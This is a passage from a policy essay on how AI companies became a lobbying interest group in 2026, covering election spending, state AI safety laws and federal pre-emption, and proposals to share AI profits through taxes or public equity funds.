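All of this assumes that a threatened profession keeps the means to defend itself. Max Molden questions that assumption in an Econlib essay on German tax consultants, because AI could take away the income that pays for their lobbying. He suggests that a technology might in this way peacefully break up entrenched interest groups, which Olson thought took a war.

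But Molden expects the consultants to first mount "a final, fierce lobbying blitz" for rules such as the compulsory human stamp. The essay concludes that AI offers only a temporary opportunity, and that the public has to be roused to use it.

A rough calculation shows that a profession can keep lobbying for much longer if it wins protection before AI takes most of its income. Suppose a profession earns 1 billion euros a year and spends 1% of it on lobbying. If AI takes 30% of the remaining income each year, the lobbying budget falls from 10 million to 1.7 million euros in five years. If the profession first wins a stamp rule that preserves 60% of its income, the budget settles at 6 million, and it can defend the rule indefinitely. The licensing record suggests that the second outcome is common, because states hardly ever repealed a licence while people still earned a living from it.

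Groups can also have influence without money. The Massachusetts drivers are not rich, and New York's medallion owners got debt relief after losing most of their wealth. Both groups had many members and a sympathetic story. Professions with few members and high incomes, such as tax consultants, fit Molden's argument better, since they have little else to offer a politician once they lose that income. They may also face opposition from AI companies, which now do their own lobbying.

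A stamp rule would be hard to enforce against households, because a tax office cannot easily tell whether a taxpayer used AI to write a return. The rule would mostly catch companies that sell finished returns, and their customers could switch to preparing their own. Tax consultants would keep the businesses with complicated affairs, which pay the highest fees, and lose everyone else. Molden's prediction is easy to track because professional associations publish their membership and often their accounts. If dues start to fall in a profession before its legislature has passed a stamp rule, the window Molden predicts has opened in that profession.

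## How the AI industry became an interest group

In the dispute over driverless taxis, the AI company was a newcomer facing organised drivers. AI companies are now organising too. Since late 2024 they and their investors have hired lobbyists, paid for election advertising and asked Congress to override state laws on AI. Some of these efforts could open markets that professions protect, but most concern the rules for AI itself.

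### A race between regulators and the industry

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes the regulation of a new technology as a race between the regulator's learning and the industry's growing political power. When a government already understands a technology, it can write the right rule before the industry is strong enough to object. With a new technology, nobody knows the right rule at first. Laboratory tests reveal some harms, but most effects on society appear only when many people use the technology, so the regulator has to let the industry grow in order to learn. Growth also brings the industry money, staff and customers, which it can turn into political power. By the time the regulator knows which rule to write, the industry may be able to block it.

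Callander gives no numbers, but an invented example shows how growth affects whether a regulator can act in time. Suppose the regulator needs evidence from $100 billion of cumulative AI sales to know which rule works, and the industry can block any rule once it sells more than $60 billion a year. If sales start at $5 billion and double every year, cumulative sales pass $100 billion in the fifth year. Annual sales are then $80 billion, so the regulator is too late. If sales instead grow by half each year, cumulative sales pass $100 billion in the sixth year, when annual sales are $38 billion and the regulator can still act. Faster growth can produce the evidence sooner and still leave the regulator too late, because evidence builds up from all past use while the industry's power depends on its current size.

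Callander takes the idea of learning through use from the economist Joshua Gans but changes Gans's argument. Gans worked out when a government should let a risky industry grow, and when it should speed up that growth to learn about harms earlier. In Callander's account, speeding up growth has another drawback, because withdrawing the technology gets harder every year as its makers gain the power to resist.

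Companies could shorten the race by telling the regulator what they know. Callander and Li found in earlier work that a regulator has trouble getting this information from firms that hope to profit, and more trouble when the market is more competitive. Competition that lowers prices for customers may therefore also leave regulators less informed.

### Where political power comes from

Politicians want votes, and they can safely ignore a voter who will not change sides over an issue. An interest group matters to them if it can deliver votes, directly or indirectly. Callander lists four sources of this power: the number of voters in an industry and its suppliers, a message the public finds sympathetic, money, and the location of the votes. Location matters because, under the electoral system, a million grateful customers in a state that one party always wins are worth less to a politician than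 ten thousand in a close district.

By 2026 the AI industry had plenty of money but few votes of its own, since the labs employ far fewer people than the Massachusetts drivers' union represents. More than a billion people use AI, but hardly any of them would change their vote to protect a company whose product they can replace with a rival's.

The industry's message was unpopular. Seven in ten Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, according to a Gallup poll cited in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Data centres seem to have created opponents around the country rather than the local support that arms factories give defence companies. A finished data centre employs few people, and its neighbours worry about noise, water and electricity bills.

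### Early firms and their technology

Lobbying can also determine which AI designs companies develop. The first companies to succeed in a market are usually the first to gain political influence, which they can use against competitors as well as regulators. Suppose the leading labs all build models that write out their reasoning in words, and a newcomer has an idea for a cheaper design that does not. The leaders could lobby for a safety standard that requires written reasoning. A newcomer who expects this will copy the leaders' design from the start and never try the cheaper one.

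Technologies also get locked in when firms become more skilled by repeating what they already do, but that kind of lock-in at least produces better products. Callander sees no such benefit when lobbying is the cause. The example also shows that such lobbying is hard to recognise, because a standard that requires written reasoning might really make models easier to check.

Callander proposes two remedies. One is to put an independent agency in charge of AI, to keep market power from turning into political power. An agency is easier to protect from industry influence than a legislature, since overruling it takes a new law, which usually needs 60 of 100 votes in the US Senate. Industries capture agencies too, so Callander would create a new agency early, or at least clearly put one existing agency in charge. Otherwise companies can seek out the friendliest of several regulators. Whether the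 agency hires lawyers, economists or engineers also affects which problems it notices.

The other remedy is to shape the industry so that no company has all the sources of political power. For example, rules could keep the companies with the most money separate from those with many jobs and a popular message. The industry might then split into rival political camps, each with a reason to reveal what the other hides. AI companies split in 2025 without any rule requiring it.

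### What the companies spend

Lobbying in Washington is the older channel, and the largest technology companies still dominate it. The table shows federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. The second-quarter figures come from Stan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. The half-year figures for Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI come from *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, an article on the Norwegian news site digi.no that reports Financial Times research.

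| Millions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | about 7.0 | 6.0 | about 13 |
| Google | – | – | 6.5 |
| Microsoft | – | – | 5.0 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Oracle | – | 2.0 | – |
| Nvidia | – | 1.3 | – |

The labs' lobbying spending started from a low base and is growing fast. Anthropic's half-year spending was nearly three times what it was a year earlier, and OpenAI's nearly twice, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in that quarter at about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second.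 Applying 23% growth to the table's figures gives only about $5.4 million, so POGO must count some spending that the other tallies omit. Its growth rate is probably a better guide than its total.

These sums are tiny for the companies. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent 17 cents on federal lobbying for every $1,000 of revenue, which fits the old puzzle of why political spending is so low. The money still buys a lot of attention. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for six technology and AI companies in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress. Anthropic and OpenAI told Congress they lobbied on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement.

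Election money is newer and much larger. The Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter limits on such money, counts over $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave before the 2026 elections to industry-linked super PACs and to groups that need not name their donors. Smaller totals elsewhere measure different things. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that AI-focused committees had raised $107 million by mid-August and spent $55.5 million on federal races. By the election they had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

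Most of the spending came from two opposed networks, each with one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. The network supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Companies on this side argue that fifty sets of state rules would slow development and help China (Stan 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*).

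Public First, which started a few months later, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to the network on condition that none of it be spent on elections, and said the group opposes overriding state laws unless Congress enacts stronger protection. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that also favors regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

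Public First puts money behind regulation, although the head of a group that wants more regulation told POGO that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Because the industry is split, politicians hear two versions of what AI companies need, much as Callander hoped. But both versions come from people who build or fund AI. Where the two camps agree, for example on keeping the price of their products out of politics, no third network speaks for customers.

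### The cryptocurrency precedent

AI donors copied a method that the cryptocurrency industry developed for the 2024 elections, when, according to Callander, that industry was the country's largest political contributor. Its main super PAC, Fairshake, raised a very large fund and spent it attacking candidates who favoured strict rules and supporting friendly ones in both parties. Fairshake claimed credit when the Ohio senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry, lost that year, and reported that its side had won 91% of its races. In July 2025 Congress passed a law that much of the industry wanted, the GENIUS Act, which covers digital tokens tied to the dollar.

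A group's win rate is poor evidence of its influence. In 2024, Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to the exchange Coinbase, endorsed 39 candidates, of whom 27 had at least a 90% chance of winning and 32 were incumbents (White 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). A group that gave one dollar to each of 50 candidates with a 95% chance of winning could expect a 95% win rate.

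Fairshake reported winning 86 of 93 races in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million had backed losing candidates. When Brown ran again in Ohio, the industry spent $64 million to stop him, more than it had spent on any previous race. He won.

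The two Ohio contests weaken the claim that crypto money beat Brown in 2024. Donald Trump carried the state by about 11 points that year, which could explain Brown's loss without Fairshake's spending, and in 2026 the national mood favoured Democrats. But the money may still have influenced Congress by frightening lawmakers. White argues that much of the industry's influence there came from lawmakers' fear of it, and legislators in 2025 could fear losing as Brown had, whether or not the money had caused his defeat.

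### What AI money achieved in 2026

The two AI networks spent $50.7 million on primary elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Over $20 million of that went to the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-authored New York's RAISE Act on AI safety. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

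Bores came second. In Tullock's contest, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the spending, so the side that spent $15 million of the $23.1 million would have had about a two-in-three chance. We cannot tell from one race whether the attacks worked, or whether voters disliked the money spent for Bores as much as the money spent against him. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain a friendly vote. Its spending may still have shown other legislators that sponsoring an AI law can bring well-funded attacks.

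The industry then changed its tactics as anger over data centres and lost jobs grew in both parties. Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Sledge calculated in late October that 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

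Most of the candidates whom AI groups helped in close races lost. The table gives the main cases from White's tally.

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Alabama District 2 | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques lost in November |
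| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
| North Carolina District 1 | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary, then $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado District 8 | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |

The spending in Alabama and Colorado came from Public First, and the $612,000 against Buckhout came from the Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists. Both groups want stronger AI rules, and their side won two of these races and lost one. In South Carolina, the winning Democrat, Annie Andrews, had called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Stan puts the spending there at $4.8 million, somewhat more than White does.

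The midterm results are weak evidence that AI money repelled voters, because Democrats won both chambers of Congress and most of the AI money in close general-election races supported Republicans, who would have done badly anyway. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centres with helping to decide key races, whereas *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. The ballot measures are better evidence about public opinion because they had no party label, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of the 41 measures.

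### The attempt to override state laws

Leading the Future and its allies most wanted pre-emption, a federal law or rule that overrides state laws on the same matter. They had a friendly president and a Republican Congress for almost two years but still did not get a statute.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. By November, Republican leaders were circulating new language to block state enforcement (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). When that failed too, the administration issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous from part of a federal broadband fund.

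Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and that in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws, and no court had settled the matter by late November. States meanwhile passed more AI laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

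Colorado is the clearest case of a state that backed down. Its 2024 law required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and in May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mostly requires notices. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits probably helped bring about the change, but Polis had voiced doubts about the original law when he signed it, and the legislature had already delayed it once.

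Congress may now choose a different kind of pre-emption. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the FRONTIER Act, which would override state laws for three years. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate the companies and people who use AI, and protect children. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

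After the election, Trahan called for a floor instead. Federal law would then override only state laws that protect people less. A floor would deny Leading the Future most of what it wanted, because companies would still face different rules in different states. It would also create disputes over which law protects people more. For example, a state might require faster incident reports than the federal law but accept less detailed ones.

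### Three state laws and their earlier drafts

The fight over pre-emption matters because states have been writing the American rules for AI labs. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois' SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of the largest developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described this that month as the first such requirement in any state.

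The laws in California and New York are weaker than earlier versions. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, hire an independent auditor every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got several, and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53 kept the disclosure requirements but dropped the others.

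| Provision | Earlier version | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| California: independent audits | Every year from 2030 (2025 draft of SB 53) | None |
| New York: release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No ban |
| New York: largest fine for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| New York: companies covered | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in annual revenue |

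The size of the fine mattered far less than the ban on releasing a dangerous model, which could have stopped a product that a lab had spent billions on. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, so even the original $10 million fine would have cost it little more than an hour's revenue.

Still, the laws that passed may help regulators in Callander's race. A legislature can pass a disclosure law without knowing the right rule, and the law increases what officials learn from each dollar of AI sales. In the example above, suppose incident reports double the evidence from each sale, so the regulator needs to see only $50 billion of sales. With sales doubling every year, the total passes that amount in the fourth year, when annual sales are $40 billion, and the regulator is in time. This holds only if companies report honestly and officials read the reports.

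California's bill lost its audit requirement, but Illinois later passed one into law. A company that defeats a provision in one state may have to defeat it again in the next, which gives the industry a strong reason to want one national law. The FRONTIER Act as introduced could have taken away states' power to require audits, while a federal law that set only minimum standards would let Illinois keep its requirement.

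### Blocking rules and shaping them

An industry can capture regulation by preventing it or by getting rules that its rivals cannot afford to follow. Companies publicly oppose rules in the first case and support them in the second, so either position can be read as a sign of capture. If both are always read that way, no position a lab takes could count as evidence against capture.

The main costs of the California and New York laws mostly fall on larger developers, which is evidence that large labs didn't shape the laws to burden smaller competitors. The full duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, and California gives smaller developers of advanced models lighter ones. If full compliance costs $5 million a year, a lab with revenue of $400 million avoids most or all of that cost, while a lab just above the threshold pays 1% of its revenue. Anthropic, at its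 third-quarter revenue rate, would pay less than 0.01%. It would pay the same without the threshold, so the exemption benefits its smaller rivals.

So compliance costs in these two states do not fit the second kind of capture. If anything, the thresholds suggest that somebody defended the small firms. Olson's theory might not have predicted this, since companies that do not exist yet cannot lobby. But their investors can, and a venture capital firm that owns parts of many start-ups and expects to own parts of others has an encompassing interest in entrants as a class, though not in the public.

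One drawback of the exemption is that revenue is a poor measure of danger. A lab that gives away a very capable model may earn little and so avoid the strictest duties. Both states also define advanced models partly by the amount of computing used to train them, which fits how today's leading labs work. A lab that reached the same abilities with much less computing might not be covered at all.

Later rules could still favour the leaders. The standard for the Illinois audits has to be written before 2028, and the companies with the most experience of testing models will have the most influence over it. A standard built around their methods would be the lock-in that Callander describes. Large customers might also demand the audit from every supplier, including labs that the law exempts. An exempt lab with revenue of $50 million might then pay $2 million for an audit, or 4% of its revenue, to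 keep its customers.

A single national law could help new labs compete, because a patchwork of state rules could protect the leaders. Suppose each state's rules cost $2 million a year to follow. Fifty sets would cost $100 million, which a lab with annual revenue of $68 billion would barely notice but a lab with revenue of $600 million could hardly bear. In 2026 this was mostly a future risk, because few states had laws for AI developers and New York had copied much of California's. A national law that merely cancelled the state rules would save small labs almost nothing, since they were already largely exempt, and would free large labs from scrutiny.

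### What the record can show about influence

The public can see what the industry spent and which laws passed, but not which laws would have passed without the money. Losing elections therefore does not prove that the spending failed. Suppose ten legislators dropped plans for strict AI bills after seeing the attacks on Bores. Public records would show one race and $8.1 million in spending, but not the ten abandoned bills.

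Successes are just as hard to interpret. A super PAC supports candidates who already agree with it, so their later votes in its favour prove little about its influence. Ansolabehere and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing each legislator with his or her own earlier record, but most members whom AI money helped elect have no earlier record on AI. The Italian method, which compares narrow winners with narrow losers, needs thousands of elections, and White had counted only twelve decided competitive races for crypto and AI together.

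Early drafts are better evidence of what the laws would have been without lobbying, and judging by them, the industry probably did weaken the laws. In California and New York, the provisions that companies had fought hardest were dropped. Comparing drafts with final laws overstates lobbying's effect if sponsors ask for more than they expect to get, or if governors wanted some of the changes for their own reasons. Newsom, for instance, argued when he vetoed SB 1047 that it regulated models by size and ignored how risky their uses were.

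Pre-emption is firmer evidence because the industry's main demand was specific and public. Despite the president's support and more than $100 million for elections, the industry did not get a statute in two years. This counts against the idea that AI companies can buy whatever they want in Washington. It is weaker evidence about their power to block laws. Congress also passed no general safety law for AI developers, but it fails to pass most bills, with or without lobbyists. The industry needed Congress to act against the states, while its opponents only had to keep the law as it was, the same advantage that had helped the drivers in Massachusetts.

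AI donors will probably keep spending because so much money is at stake. Smith reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the election. Much of that fall may have had nothing to do with regulation. But if even 1% of it came from investors expecting stricter rules for AI, that expectation cost shareholders $25 billion, well over a hundred times what AI donors had given.

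The next Congress will provide a better test when it takes up the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's floor and the original limit on state laws differ in a few lines that most voters will never read, and earlier studies of recorded votes could not detect influence on details like these. If members who supported a floor before the lobbying began then accept a limit without giving a public reason, that would be the best evidence yet that the money influences Congress.

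## How the public could take a share

Some AI companies that lobby over safety rules have also offered to share their profits. The best-known offer is OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of ideas released in April 2026 that the company calls "early and exploratory". One idea is a fund that would own shares on behalf of every citizen. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also suggested higher taxes on large capital gains, corporate taxes on "sustained AI-driven returns" and taxes related to automated labour, but did not say who would pay into the fund.

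Anthropic's plan, as The Decoder describes it, would tie how much is shared to the unemployment rate. A rate of around 5% would bring investment accounts for newborns and reform of occupational licensing, and around 10% would bring larger unemployment benefits. New taxes, a basic income or a wealth fund would follow only if unemployment passed its historic highs. AI companies could therefore collect large rents without triggering more sharing, as long as most people kept their jobs.

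### Taxes on profit

Whether a tax on profit discourages investment depends on which costs a company may deduct. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) distinguishes the normal return, the minimum investors need to fund a project, from rent, the profit above that minimum. Taxing only the rent does not change which projects are worth building.

Suppose a lab spends $100 million training a model that earns $108 million a year later, and investors can get 8% elsewhere. An ordinary 25% tax takes $2 million of the $8 million profit, which leaves investors with 6%, so they put their money elsewhere. Under the cash-flow tax that Korinek and Lockwood describe, the lab can instead deduct the whole $100 million immediately. This saves it $25 million in tax, and it later pays 25% of the $108 million, or $27 million. Its investors have in effect put in $75 million and received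 $81 million, which is still an 8% return.

If the model earns $150 million instead, the lab pays $37.5 million. That is $10.5 million more than before, a quarter of the $42 million of rent. The lab can't easily pass this on to customers, because if a sole supplier's most profitable price for a lease check is $90, it is still $90 when the government takes a quarter of the rent.

A cash-flow tax is hard to apply to labs that lose money, because a deduction is worth nothing to a lab that owes no tax. If OpenAI's taxable loss in the third quarter of 2026 matched its adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, a 25% cash-flow tax with refunds would require the government to pay it about $2.7 billion. Few legislators would vote for that, but without refunds the tax penalises risk, because it takes a share of the winners' profits and none of the losers' losses. Suppose ten labs each spend $1 billion,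 nine fail, and the tenth earns $11 billion. The winner's profit looks like an enormous rent, but the ten labs together made only 10% on what they spent.

Companies can also move profit abroad. A lab can let a subsidiary in a low-tax country own its model, then pay the subsidiary to use it. Chip factories and data centres are harder to move, but much of the profit comes from designs and software. The labs, the chip designers and their investors are few enough to organise against the tax. The revenue would go into the general budget, where no particular group would notice if it shrank.

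Timing is another problem. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* models a monopolist whose early profits are smaller than the losses of the workers AI replaces, so a profit tax cannot fully compensate them at first. The government would also have to tax people whose wages AI raises, such as the engineers who build it. Profits become large enough only later, which is consistent with leading AI labs still making losses in late 2026.

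### Taxes on wealth and spending

People who own AI companies pay capital gains tax on their shares, but usually only when they sell. An American founder can borrow against shares and live on the loan, and heirs who sell the shares later owe no tax on the gains made before the founder died. Raising the rate gives owners more reason to put off selling. Founders and venture capitalists would oppose a higher rate, and they could find allies among farmers and small-business owners who expect to sell their land or businesses one day.

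In *The future of tax policy* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to matter most if AI reduces the share of income that goes to workers. They cite an estimate that about three quarters of US federal revenue comes from labour. A constant consumption tax of 25% has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth, because $100 of wages or wealth then buys only $80 of goods. Someone who made a fortune on AI shares therefore pays the tax when they spend it. The tax doesn't reduce the reward for saving, so it discourages investment less than a tax on capital income.

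However, money spent on influence largely escapes a consumption tax. An investor who spends $1 million a year on living expenses and gives $25 million to a super PAC would pay tax only on the $1 million. Retailers would oppose the tax, and so would pensioners, who would pay it when they spend savings from wages that were already subject to income tax.

### Taxes on AI use, chips and electricity

In two Brookings papers, Korinek and Lockwood accept taxes on AI services that households buy but oppose taxes on AI that businesses use to make other things. Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's economic advisory council, but there is good reason for the distinction because taxes on business purchases build up with each sale. Suppose a lab charges a software company $6 for a lease check, the software company adds $2, and a law firm adds another $2. A 10% tax on the client's bill alone raises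 the price from $10 to $11, while a 10% tax on each of the three sales raises it to about $12.60. A company that did all three jobs itself would pay the tax only once, so taxing every sale would favour large companies over small specialised ones.

A fixed fee per word or token would also raise the price of cheap models by a larger percentage. A fee of $1 per million tokens of output would add 5% to the $20 that Anthropic charges for Opus 5.5, but would have added 25% to the $4 that Moonshot charged in May 2026. A fee set as a percentage of the price would avoid this.

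Taxing only households' AI spending would raise little. Consumers worldwide spent about $14.2 billion on AI in 2025. Even if all of that came from Americans, a 10% tax would raise about $5 per American adult. To raise more, the government would have to tax businesses, and ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026) objects that taxes on tokens, compute or automation would make AI more expensive to adopt. Korinek and Lockwood agree about business use.

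They would tax AI capital only in a much later economy, in which AI systems produce most output and reinvest it, making little for people to consume. The government would then have to decide how much of a growing stock to take each year, as a forester decides how many trees to cut. In their simple version, they put the best annual tax at about 4% of the stock, equal to the rate at which people discount the future.

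Electricity taxes have made more progress than token taxes. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Virginia approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. The tax is easy to collect because utilities already measure consumption, but companies may build their next data centres in other states. People who live near data centres are organised, and their electricity bills give them a reason to support the tax. In Congress, Senator Mark Kelly has proposed an AI Horizon Fund, with contributions from technology companies, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax. Faivre and Cen point out that the Senate can pass tax bills by a simple majority through a special budget procedure, which makes a tax easier to enact than most AI rules.

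### Public shares in AI companies

A government can take part ownership of a company instead of taxing its profit each year. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI services, AI data centres, the hardware for them or advanced robotics. Each would issue new shares to a public fund until the fund owned 50% of it. Companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI business first. The law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz had proposed this kind of levy, and they point out in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that the government need not collect taxes in cash. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells.

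Existing shareholders would pay, because they would be left with half of the company and their stake would lose about half its value. Taking shares once, without warning, would not affect investments that companies had already made. But investors would wonder whether the government might do it again, which is why Korinek and Lockwood consider a surprise levy on existing capital impractical.

The bill would also have a continuing effect on investment, because whenever a company issued new shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose a lab worth $100 billion raises $10 billion from new investors to build a data centre, and the data centre adds only $10 billion to the lab's value. The lab is now worth $110 billion, of which the fund owns half, or $55 billion. The new investors need $10 billion to break even, so the earlier private owners' stake falls from $50 billion to $45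 billion. Those earlier owners would gain only if the data centre added more than $20 billion. A lab that borrowed the money or used its own profits would avoid this problem, so the rule would hurt rich incumbents less than young companies that depend on selling shares.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund each year would provide more than $1,000 a person. That would take $350 billion a year. Because the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in dividends to cover it. Nvidia's latest quarterly net profit is equivalent to about $260 billion a year, and the leading labs are losing money. The bill would not require the fund to sell shares, but Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect that it could sell some regularly. If it sold 5% of its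 shares every year and received no dividends, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years.

The $7 trillion valuation is also uncertain, because the fund's representatives on company boards could put workers' welfare or public safety ahead of profit. There may be good reasons to do that, but private investors would then pay less for their shares, and the public's half would lose value too. The American Action Forum, a think tank, argues that government directors would slow innovation and deprive customers of new products.

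OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a much smaller stake, with every leading American AI developer giving 5% of its shares to a public fund, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* (2026). At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, OpenAI's contribution would be worth $42.6 billion. Adding 5% of Anthropic, valued at $1.5 trillion, brings the total to almost $118 billion. If the fund paid out 5% annually, each American adult would get about $22 a year.

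In July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* described OpenAI's talks with the government about a stake as very preliminary. Bearer-Friend and Polcz fear that such a deal would give the public shares without votes, on terms that a later administration could cancel. Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* suggests that the labs may be seeking insurance against regulation. The labs are also the only organised group that would gain directly if the public took a 5% stake rather than 50%.

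A fund could buy shares at the market price instead of taking them. That transfers no wealth at the start, since the fund pays $100 for shares worth $100. Korinek and Lockwood argue that it can still work as insurance, because AI shares should rise when wages, and the taxes on them, fall. But the public would bear the loss if AI disappointed, and Futurism criticises OpenAI's proposal because it would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts.

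### What each adult would receive

Suppose AI brings in $540 billion of profit a year, or $2,000 for each of about 270 million American adults. The table shows the yearly payment to each adult under three policies, assuming the companies pay out all their profit and other taxes stay the same. The 25% tax applies to profits in the United States. The 5% stake covers only the labs, as in Altman's proposal, while the 50% stake also covers cloud providers and chip designers.

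| Where the $540 billion goes | 25% profit tax | 5% stake in labs | 50% stake in US AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labs | $500 | $100 | $1,000 |
| US chip designers and cloud providers | $500 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Foreign chip and memory makers | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Licensed professions, as higher pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Half to US chip and cloud companies, a quarter to labs, a quarter abroad | $375 | $25 | $750 |

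The table overstates what the profit tax would add. The American corporate rate is already 21%, so companies that paid it in full would already be contributing $420 of the $500. Raising the rate to 25% would bring in only $80 more. The income tax would take some of the professions' gain. If customers got the whole $540 billion through lower prices, all three policies would yield nothing, but the public would already have $2,000 each.

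A consumption tax raises money wherever the profit goes. American households spend about $20 trillion a year. A 1% tax on half of that spending would raise about $100 billion, or $370 an adult. That is nearly as much as a 20% tax on all the AI profit in the example would raise. Ordinary households would pay much of the tax, but most would get back more than they paid if the government returned the money in equal payments, because people who spend a lot would pay the most.

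### Alaska, Norway and the American share deals

Two oil funds are the usual models for an AI fund, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* mentions both. Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its oil royalties into a permanent fund and barred legislators from spending the principal, but it does not protect the fund's earnings. In 2016, when oil revenue had fallen, the governor vetoed about half of the money for the residents' dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year.

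Alaska's dividend was $3,284 a person in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the Sanders bill. Residents like the dividend and politicians campaign on it, but each year it competes for money with schools, hospitals and contractors that have their own lobbyists. Alaska has no state income tax, and high earners have reason to prefer cutting the dividend to introducing one. A $1,000 cut costs every family of four $4,000, while an income tax that raised the same sum would cost rich families more.

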